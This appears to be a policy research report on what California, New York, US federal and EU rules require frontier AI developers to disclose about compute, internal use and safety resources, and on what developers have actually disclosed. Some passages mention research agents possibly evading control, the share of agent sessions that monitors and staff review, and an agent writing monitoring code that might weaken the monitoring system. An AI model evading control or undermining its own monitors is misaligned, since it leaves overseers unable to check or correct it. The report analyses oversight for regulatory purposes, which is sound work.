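Two definitions narrow the subject further. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

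- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Faster AI research is not on this list. If the sample developer's agents doubled the pace of its capabilities research, the company would have to treat the speedup as a catastrophic risk only if it made one of the listed outcomes foreseeable. Companies could reasonably differ on whether to include that connection in their assessments, though one that worries about automated research may well do so.

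The duty's scope also depends on the definition of a frontier model, and a distilled model can stay below the compute threshold. If the sample developer gave most of its research work to a small model distilled from its main one, the duty would probably not cover that work. The compute would still be in the developer's data centers, and it could get more AI labor than before because each agent would cost less to run.

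### Who can read the summaries?

The public can't see the summaries. They are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which gives people access to government documents, and Cal OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. From January 2027, Cal OES will produce an annual report with anonymized information about critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't provide for a similar report on internal use.

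SB 53 expressly lets Cal OES and the Attorney General pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies. That provision doesn't mention the summaries, so it is unclear how far Cal OES could share them.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose their risk assessments for internally used models. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the switch to confidential summaries among the changes that answered opponents' concerns. The same round of changes removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

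The Legislature justified secrecy by saying that these documents could contain information that threatens public safety or compromises the response to an incident. That concern is sensible for a document that explains how a model might escape its monitors, but much less convincing for a total of chip-hours, which a company could publish separately. However, the earlier version covered risk assessments rather than resources, so it might not have revealed that total either.

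### What a truthful summary could leave out

Suppose the sample developer sends Cal OES a short summary in which it says that it assessed whether its research agents could evade control. It writes that the agents work in isolated environments, that automated monitors check their actions, and that staff review samples of their code. It concludes that the risk is low. All of this is true, and it seems to meet the requirement.

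If the agents' compute tripled over the next year, the company could send the same summary again, and Cal OES would not know that AI labor had grown.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements, public or not, about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. If a developer's staff can review 2,000 agent sessions a day, and sessions grow from 4,000 a day in one year to 12,000 in the next, the share they check falls from half to a sixth. "Staff review samples" is accurate in both years, but in the second year it might reasonably lead Cal OES to think that staff check more than they do. If the company knew that oversight had become inadequate, leaving out the growth might make its statement misleading. The law excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a company that honestly and reasonably thought a sixth was enough would have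 a defense.

The amount of AI labor therefore matters mainly when it undermines something else the company has told the state. The company can even more easily leave out how that labor is split between safety and capabilities, since the split has little direct bearing on whether a particular agent can evade control. Work on the monitoring system is an exception, because an agent that writes monitoring code might be able to weaken the system. A company writing a careful summary would mention such work, but it wouldn't have to disclose whether the work took 2% or 40% of the agents' time.

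An employee might report what the summary omits. SB 53 protects staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. A safety researcher who believed that AI agents were working faster than reviewers could check them might be protected, but one who knew only that the company had moved chips from safety to capabilities probably would not be, unless the company's framework had promised not to do that.

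### What New York changes

New York's RAISE Act will add a second set of duties on January 1, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The lists of topics are the same, but the final text of New York's law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), requires the framework to describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. New York could use this wording to object to a vague account of governance or internal use, but the wording probably doesn't require a compute figure.

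New York requires incident reports much sooner than California does. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has. The required contents and the 24-hour rule for imminent danger are the same as in California.

New York's internal-use summaries also follow California's model, with two differences. A developer needs the state's agreement to report on a schedule other than every three months, so it can't just announce an annual one. The state may also share the summaries with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General where appropriate. Narayan proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This could let officials in different states compare what a company has told each of them,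 but comparing vague summaries would not give them precise information.

New York exempts the summaries from its public-records law, but the exemption appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. The reference may be left over from copying California's law, which puts this duty in the same section as the framework, which New York covers in section 1421. A court would probably still apply the exemption, since the act elsewhere describes the submissions as confidential.

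A geographic limit could matter more, because the act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State. If a company trained a model in Texas and only its California staff used it, the company would seem to have no duty to send New York a summary of the risks. That argument would fail once staff in a New York office started using the model.

### The disclosure statement and the new office

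New York's main addition is the disclosure statement. A large frontier developer needs a current one to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

The listed contents resemble a business registry entry: the company's names, its main address and New York offices, its owners and three contacts. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only owners of 50% or more. A reader might learn from the list that a cloud company owns part of a developer and guess where the developer gets its chips, but not how many it has or how it uses them.

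Developers file with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of New York's Department of Financial Services. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026), a local radio report from September, Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act, was the office's first full-time hire, and more staff would follow. The department's existing technology and AI specialists were already working on the law.

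The statute requires only summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, and only for risks from internal use. WRFA overstated this duty when it included "quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks" among the filings.

Large frontier developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", but the act doesn't define what the shares are proportional to. If the department chose compute, it would need every company's total compute. Revenue seems much more likely, because it already determines which developers count as large.

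From 2028, DIGIT will report annually on incidents and on any other information it considers relevant to frontier model safety. It can therefore discuss trends in internal use more freely than Cal OES can, as long as it doesn't compromise trade secrets or security. But it may not learn much from the summaries, which would limit what it can report.

A bill introduced in May, New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would give an outsider more information. Each large frontier developer would have to hire a third-party verifier every year and give it everything the company had filed with the office, unredacted versions of its published documents, and other materials reasonably necessary for the review. The verifier would look for statements about catastrophic risk that conflicted with its findings. It could discover, for example, that "staff review samples" meant a sixth of sessions. The bill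 would not require the verifier to calculate how the company divides its compute.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Office that receives filings | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
| Transparency report | Seven basic items, plus four summaries from large developers | Same |
| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten |
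| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the office agrees to |
| Required contents of a summary | None specified | None specified |
| Public access to summaries | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt, despite the apparent drafting slip |
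| Sharing summaries with other agencies | Not expressly mentioned | At the office's discretion |
| Disclosure statement | None | Names, addresses, owners and contacts, at least every two years |
| Annual report | Anonymized incidents, from 2027 | Incidents and other relevant safety information, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the law itself | Yes | No |
| Required figures for compute, energy, staff or budget | None | None |

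## What did the 2023 US executive order require, and what has followed it?

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports on the training of very large AI models and on very large computing clusters. The cluster reports set it apart from the rules in the EU, California and New York, which do not require a company to report how much computing power it has. President Joe Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, before the department had made the reporting requirements a permanent rule.

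### The two duties

The first duty, in section 4.2(a) of the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), applied to companies developing "dual-use foundation models" or showing an intent to develop them. These are broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Safeguards against misuse did not exempt a model. The companies had to keep the government informed about:

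- their current and planned activities in training, developing or producing such models, and how they protected training from sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to meet safety objectives

The second duty applied to any company, person or organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. The duty could therefore have applied to a cloud company that had never trained a model.

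The order also required the department to propose rules under which US cloud companies would have had to report when a foreign customer used their services to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reports would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run, but not necessarily its size.

### How many chips make a large cluster?

The order set interim thresholds, which applied until the department defined its own:

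- For most models, the threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations.
- For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, it was 10^23.
- A cluster had to be in a single data center, with its machines networked at over 100 gigabits per second, and have a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

The biological threshold was low enough to affect small companies and university labs. On H100s at 40% utilization, 10^23 operations take about 70,000 chip-hours, which cost about $140,000 at $2 an hour.

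The cluster threshold is a speed, so the number of chips it takes is:

chips = 10^20 ÷ peak FLOP/s per chip

The answer depends on whether the holder uses the chip's 16-bit speed or its 8-bit speed, which is twice as high. Nvidia's advertised speeds double again with "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero.

| Peak speed used | FLOP/s per H100 | H100s needed |
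|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 51,000 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 25,000 |

At the 16-bit speed and 40% utilization, a cluster just large enough to require reporting could train a model with 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

The order didn't specify whether to use a chip's 16-bit or 8-bit speed. Suppose the sample developer keeps its 400,000 H100s in four data centers of 100,000 each. At 16-bit speed, each site reaches 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second, just under the threshold, so the developer would have no clusters to report. At 8-bit speed, it would have to report all four.

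### Why a defense law?

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the government ensure US industry can supply the national defense. The law allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect books and property, and take sworn testimony. The president can use these powers for studies of what the defense industry can produce. Presidents had delegated them to the Commerce Department, which passed them to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

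In a proposed rule published on September 11, 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), BIS explained how AI safety tests related to defense production. BIS argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know, it said, how many companies were building such models or had the hardware to do so. It also needed to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use and secure against attack, and which dangerous capabilities an adversary might exploit.

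The law also prohibits the government from publishing confidential business information collected this way unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. The public would therefore not normally have seen a report on a computing cluster.

### Quarterly notices and follow-up questions

The proposed rule split reporting into two steps. A company would first email BIS a short notice each quarter if it was carrying out or planning a training run above 10^26 operations, or acquiring a large cluster. The notice would have to cover plans for the next six months. For example, if the sample developer intended to start its main run on September 1, it would have to include the run in its April 15 notice. But if it decided on April 20 to start a run on May 1, BIS might not hear about it until July 15.

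BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any requests for clarification. Once a company had nothing new to report, it would have to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters. Companies that failed to comply would risk civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen.

BIS estimated that zero to 15 well-resourced technology companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. The low end was plausible because, as BIS noted, the 10^26 threshold exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. BIS put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

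The proposal also changed the cluster test by raising the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second, excluding sparsity and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. If the sample developer's four sites had fast enough links between them, they might then count as one cluster, well above the threshold. BIS still didn't say whether to use the 16-bit or the 8-bit speed.

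The draft rule said little about what cluster holders would have to tell BIS. It listed topics that the follow-up questions must address, and these matched the order's first duty: training activities, weights, red-team results and other safety or national security information. The list omitted the location and computing power of clusters. BIS could still have asked about them, because the list was a minimum and the order required that information, but a final rule would have been clearer if it had included them.

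### What the government collected before the revocation

BIS started collecting information before proposing the rule. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. The proposed rule confirms that BIS received information in response, but doesn't give the number of companies or any of their answers, or state whether the survey asked how they used their compute.

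The survey went to model developers, so it may have missed companies that owned large clusters without training such models. The proposed rule would have covered those companies and replaced the one-time survey with regular updates.

Comments on the proposal closed on October 11, 2024, a little over three months before the change of administration. Hinckley Allen had expected a final rule within months, but BIS does not appear to have issued one. The executive order that the proposal was meant to carry out has since been revoked. The revocation didn't repeal the Defense Production Act, so whether the government could now use that statute to demand compute data is a separate legal question.

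### What the cluster reports would have shown

BIS could have used the cluster reports to estimate a company's total compute, which is the denominator of a safety share. If the sample developer had reported all four sites using the 16-bit speed, BIS would have known their combined maximum speed, 3.96 × 10^20 operations per second. Assuming 40% utilization, BIS could then have estimated the developer's total for the year at about 5.0 × 10^27 operations.

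BIS could also have asked for the size of the main training run, 3.0 × 10^26 operations, and calculated that it took 6% of the year's compute. The EU's notification doesn't reveal this share because it gives the size of the run but not the year's total. BIS would still not have known how the other 94% was divided among customers, experiments, research agents and safety work.

Even the denominator, a company's total compute, would often have been wrong for companies that rent or share chips. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024, and it is unclear whether a tenant "possesses" a cluster. If only the owner had to report, the cloud company would have reported the figure, which might have included chips other customers were using. Google owns its clusters but uses them for much more than Google DeepMind's research, so dividing DeepMind's safety compute by Google's total would make the share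 used for safety look far too small. The totals would also have left out clusters below the reporting threshold.

The order's wording left room for questions about allocation. "Activities related to training, developing, or producing" a model could include running the experiments that led to it and using AI agents to write its training code. BIS could have asked how many chip-hours each took. Its industry surveys usually include questions about employment and R&D, so a question about the size of a safety team would not have been very different. Alignment research unconnected to any particular model would have been harder to include under this wording, though BIS might have used the proposed rule's broader category of information on safety and reliability.

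### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order focuses on cybersecurity and directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. It doesn't require developers to report training runs, clusters or compute.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and the partners may get the model well before the public does.

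Testing capabilities directly can cover models that a compute threshold could miss, such as a small distilled model that is good at hacking. But with such tests, the government no longer needs a compute figure to decide which models to cover, so it has less reason to ask developers for one.

The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and Just Security, a law and policy publication, notes that the order doesn't invoke the statutory authority such licensing would need. Under the 2023 order, by contrast, companies had to answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part.

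A presidential memorandum signed three days later may be the closest thing to a successor to the cluster reports. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on data center security, which could include sharing information. Officials may learn about particular facilities this way, but the Service doesn't mention any duty to report those facilities' computing power.

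### What developers hand over now

Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the government finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The technology blog Techdirt, citing Axios, reported that the White House had invited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to a briefing on it. Open models would reportedly be excluded. Because of the briefing, the large companies know more about the rules than their smaller competitors do. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that a left-right coalition wanted the government to publish the rules.

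The best public evidence of what a developer has told the government comes from OpenAI. When it announced GPT-5.6 on June 26, before the framework was finished, OpenAI said it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the government. It also said it was limiting the launch to a small group of partners at the government's request, and had told the government who they were. The plans could have included how much compute OpenAI intended to use, but nothing in the statement suggests they did. The Congressional Research Service expects that companies in the framework may face probing questions about topics such as model architecture, training data and red-team results, but its examples don't include compute or staffing.

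How voluntary this cooperation is remains disputed. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, quotes the OpenAI statement and argues that companies have little real choice. Two weeks before that launch, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public access. It is reasonable to think OpenAI took this into account. Still, the episode shows that the government can influence a release, which is different from collecting data on how a company divides its compute.

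The administration has also reportedly told the Commerce-affiliated body that evaluates advanced AI to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

### The refusal to release the framework

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government quickly released a first batch of 132 pages but redacted nearly all of it. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in the batch beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions.

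In October the framework was still unpublished. In the legal publication Lawfare, Adam Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

In September, Protect Democracy reached an agreement with the government over its lawsuit. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had nevertheless declined, in a letter from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, to produce key documents. The government may ask participating developers about compute under the framework. The June order gives little reason to expect this, since its benchmark measures a model's cyber capabilities,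 but outsiders cannot check without the framework's text.

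## What have developers disclosed about compute in practice?

The largest AI developers publish almost nothing about the compute behind their flagship models. Better figures exist for some smaller companies and open models and, since October 2026, for Anthropic's total spending, which it disclosed to sell shares.

The table covers six large developers as of December 2026. The second column is about the flagship model each had on the market in mid-2025. A dash means there is no known public figure.

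| Developer | Training compute, in operations | Energy or emissions | Company-wide compute | AI labor | Safety resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4: — | — | $8.9 billion expense, first half of 2026 | About 12% of AI R&D compute, one week of July 2026 | About 6% of AI R&D compute, same week |
| OpenAI | o3: — | — | Leaked accounts only | — | Names of teams, July 2026 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5: — | 0.24 watt-hours for a median text prompt, August 2025 | Part of Alphabet's accounts | Over a quarter of new code, October 2024 | — |
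| Meta | Llama 4: — | 1,999 tons of CO2 equivalent for training, 2025 | Part of Meta's accounts | — | Names of teams, July 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 3: — | — | Part of SpaceX's accounts | — | — |
| Mistral | Medium 3: — | — | — | — | — |

### Nine questions about compute

Most of the evidence on flagship models comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately, and the companies could then contest the results.

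Nine of the questions are about compute. They ask whether a company discloses:

- the compute used in the final training run, and the total including experiments
- how long the run took, on what hardware, and who provided it
- the run's energy use, carbon emissions and water use
- how the company divides compute among the teams that build and release the model

The scoring criteria in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* are lenient. One significant figure is enough for training compute, while the EU's form asks for two. A company that can't estimate its energy use because a cloud provider has the data still earns the point if it explains what is missing. This resembles the disputed "N/A" option in the EU's form.

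| Points out of nine | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | IBM, Writer |
| 4 | DeepSeek |
| 2 | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 1 | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0 | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The four companies that scored one point all earned it by disclosing that they use their own data centers. Without IBM and Writer, the average is about one point out of nine. Wan and colleagues note that the developers of the models thought to have used the most compute disclose the least.

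IBM and Writer also published the costs of their models, which were cheap. IBM put the cost of Granite 3 8B at $10 million: $4 million for data processing, $2 million for searching for good training settings, $2 million for the final pre-training run, and $2 million for post-training and related experiments. Writer reported $7 million to $8 million, of which about $6 million was for compute and $1.5 million for R&D. Neither breakdown has an entry for safety. The two are hard to compare because IBM combines post-training with related experiments and Writer doesn't explain what it counts as R&D.

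The average score across all 100 questions rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the test, since the researchers replaced 55 questions and made others stricter. AI21 Labs is a clearer example of declining disclosure. It disclosed 6 × 10^23 FLOP and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours in 2024, but neither figure in 2025.

The 2025 edition appears to be the latest, and its scores don't cover any model released since mid-2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still relies on that edition.

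### What regulators may know that the public doesn't

A company with a low score didn't publish the figures, but regulators may still have them. Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code in full, so the AI Office can request compute and energy figures for their new models. The Commission should also have compute estimates for the largest of these models from the developers' notifications. However, developers may not have documented these figures yet for the 13 models in the index, because the grace period for older models runs until August 2027.

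Signing the Code doesn't seem to go with openness about compute. The eight signatories in the index, counting xAI, scored 11 points higher overall than the other five companies, but mostly on topics such as usage policies. On the compute questions, IBM and Writer earned 18 of the signatories' 21 points. The other six averaged half a point, compared with 1.8 for the companies that hadn't signed. (This says little about the Code's effects, because the researchers had gathered most of their information before it came out.)

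### The question about allocation

Of the index's compute questions, the ninth comes closest to covering the share of compute that goes to safety. To answer it, a company should state how much compute each team involved in training the model received, or estimate this from the past year's use. The sample answer gives 15% to safety, 60% to pre-training, 15% to post-training and 5% to infrastructure. No company reported these figures, which add up to only 95%.

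DeepSeek earned the point without mentioning safety. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, its papers list hours on Nvidia H800 chips for each stage of training:

| Stage | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of the base model, V3 | 2,664,000 |
| Extending how much text V3 can handle | 119,000 |
| Post-training of V3 | 5,000 |
| Training R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model | about 101,000 |
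| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 |
| Training R1, the released model | about 41,000 |

The rows are stages of work rather than teams, and pre-training accounts for 91% of the total. If DeepSeek had a safety team that ran its own tests, the compute for those tests would not be in any row.

The sample developer could answer in the same way. It would report 210 million chip-hours for its main run and 70 million for synthetic data, a 75–25 split, and leave out its 105 million chip-hours of safety work. Dividing the compute by team would be more informative, but the question covers only the teams that build and release one model, so alignment research unconnected to that model could still be missing.

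### OpenAI's flagship and its open model

In its own report on o3, OpenAI entered "Not disclosed" for all nine compute questions. It did not even name its compute provider, although its reliance on Microsoft was widely known.

OpenAI was more open about a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. In the model card, it reported that training took 2.1 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization, that is about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $4.2 million. OpenAI was evidently able to calculate and publish a figure for training compute. It had less to lose by doing so in this case, since outsiders can already learn a good deal about an open model by examining it.

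Releasing a model's weights doesn't guarantee disclosure, though. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta released Llama 4's weights without a technical report. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

### Energy per prompt

Some companies publish the energy use or emissions of an average chatbot exchange. Google, for example, said in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours. Wan and colleagues object that such figures leave out training, and that nobody can work out the total without knowing how much people use the model.

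If a company's users send a billion prompts a day and the median prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, multiplying the two gives 240 MWh a day, or about 88,000 MWh a year. Even if the number of prompts is known, this estimate could be far too low, because a few very long tasks can use more energy than thousands of short questions. A figure for text prompts in a consumer app also doesn't cover research agents inside the company.

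Meta instead disclosed training emissions for Llama 4, which it estimated at 1,999 tons of CO2 equivalent based on the electricity grids where it trained the model. At 0.375 tons per MWh, a US data-center average that the index uses in a sample answer, this would be about 5,300 MWh. Meta also gave a second figure of zero tons, because it buys enough clean energy to match its electricity use, but that figure can't be used to estimate compute.

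### How much of the work does AI do?

Companies have usually described AI labor as a share of code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. That figure is old, but even a current one could be a poor guide to how much compute the AI used. An agent might use thousands of chip-hours to run 500 experiments overnight and change only one line of a program, while an autocomplete tool can produce thousands of lines with very little compute.

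Anthropic estimated that AI-driven work used about 12% of its AI R&D compute. This estimate is more useful here because it measures compute directly. However, it covers only one week, and Anthropic did not have to publish or repeat it.

Anthropic made AI labor central to its plans in the prospectus for its stock market listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core business plan, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors would therefore have good reason to want a regularly reported figure for AI labor, whatever they think about safety.

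### Who answered questions about safety staff?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies based partly on a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The survey asked each company to list its technical safety teams and the approximate number of full-time researchers and engineers in each. It also asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, which any figure for the share of resources going to safety would also need to address. The question didn't cover compute or money.

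Only Z.ai gave a headcount, "10+", for a team working on product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or research areas without headcounts. The institute's 2025 comparison had listed 20 to 30 safety staff at Z.ai, but the two figures may cover different teams, so they don't show that the company cut its safety staff.

OpenAI said that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. The foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. OpenAI didn't say how much would go to safety. The money is also the foundation's, so it can't be counted when calculating what share of the developer's own spending goes to safety.

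When the survey asked about access for testing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered that outside evaluators could send more queries than ordinary customers but still had limits. Neither company gave the limit, which would have been a step toward disclosing an evaluation budget. The survey's three questions about internal use covered safety tests and safeguards, not how much the company used its models.

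Without such numbers, reviewers have to judge from what they can see. The institute told xAI to build a substantial safety team because it had found no evidence of a meaningful one. If xAI has such a team, it could show this by publishing a headcount.

### What investors got to see

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The second quarter accounted for $5.6 billion of that expense, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter, an increase of about two-thirds.

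This figure is a much better indication of the company's size than the training compute of any one model would be. At $2 per chip-hour, $8.945 billion buys about 4.5 billion H100-hours, or roughly a million H100s running for six months. The calculation is crude because the expense includes other infrastructure and Anthropic uses several kinds of chips at different prices, but the result is close to the outside estimate of 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

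The compute expense could be used to calculate the share spent on safety, but no figure for safety spending is known to have come from the filing. An investor can see that compute costs are rising quickly, but not whether safety research is growing with them. Anthropic's 6% estimate doesn't provide the missing figure, because it is a share of AI R&D compute and the expense also includes serving customers.

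The filing also covers future compute. Forlini reports plans to spend up to $567 billion, while Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion; they may be counting different contracts. A commitment to buy chips doesn't determine how the company will use them.

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, including roughly $19 billion on R&D, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. A journalist obtained the audited figures, and people familiar with the matter confirmed them. No law required OpenAI to publish the accounts, and it didn't volunteer them. The R&D total doesn't separate compute from salaries, or safety spending from capabilities spending.

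Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, expects OpenAI to go public in 2027. OpenAI may then have to publish such totals itself.

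## Could regulators demand allocation figures with the powers they have?

The European Commission can probably make a developer report how much compute it allocates to testing and managing risk. The Commission would have more trouble demanding the figures for capabilities research, which anyone calculating the share of compute that goes to safety also needs. In the United States, congressional committees have the broadest power to ask, because they don't need to suspect that a company has broken a law.

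### What the Commission can demand

The AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Its basic power, under the European Commission's *Article 91*, is to request the documentation that providers must keep, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply. The required documentation doesn't include compute allocation, so a request for it would have to rely on the "additional information" provision.

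The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. It prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and use its formal powers if those fail, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the member states' AI Board. *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, for example after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Under the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that employees have.

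An inspector with access to the hosting servers might be able to count the tokens a model generated for internal users, a figure the documentation form doesn't record. But an evaluation concerns a particular model, so it wouldn't obviously extend to the clusters where researchers train experimental models. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission also reserves the right to interview company staff.

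The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This covers breaches of the Act's duties, but also ignored requests, refused access, and incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million for a false answer about its compute. (Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, gives a lower cap of 1% for failures to provide information or access, but the article applies the 3% cap to those too.)

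### The strongest case for a request

The AI Office could justify asking a signatory of the Code about safety compute in four steps:

1. Article 55 of the Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks.
2. The company has chosen to show compliance through the Code, which requires appropriate resources, including compute, for the people responsible for those risks.
3. Nobody can judge whether an amount is appropriate without knowing the amount.
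4. The amount is therefore necessary for assessing compliance, and Article 91 covers it.

The European Commission's guidelines require governance measures throughout the life of each relevant model, but allow a provider to develop some measures once and apply them to all its models. If a company relies on one safety budget for five models, the AI Office therefore has good reason to ask about that budget. This weakens an objection a company might raise, that the Act regulates models one at a time while a compute budget belongs to the whole company.

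A request to the sample developer could cover:

- the chip-hours available to the people responsible for systemic risk, and how many they used
- the chip-hours that internal and external evaluators used for each model
- any requests for more compute that management refused, with the reasons
- the documents in which management judged the resources appropriate
- the chip-hours that went to capabilities experiments and research agents

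The first four follow closely from what the company promised. They would let the AI Office account for much of the 105 million chip-hours the developer spends on safety, though some alignment research might still be missing. The fifth is the one a company would fight. It would supply most of what the AI Office needs to calculate the share of compute spent on safety.

### Would it survive a challenge?

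The main legal test is whether the information is "necessary". EU courts have interpreted that word in competition law, where the Commission's power to request information has very similar wording. In *SEP v Commission* (1994), the Court of Justice required a connection between the information and the suspected infringement. The Commission must reasonably suppose that the information will help it determine whether the infringement took place. In 2016, the court annulled the Commission's questionnaires to several cement companies because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely.

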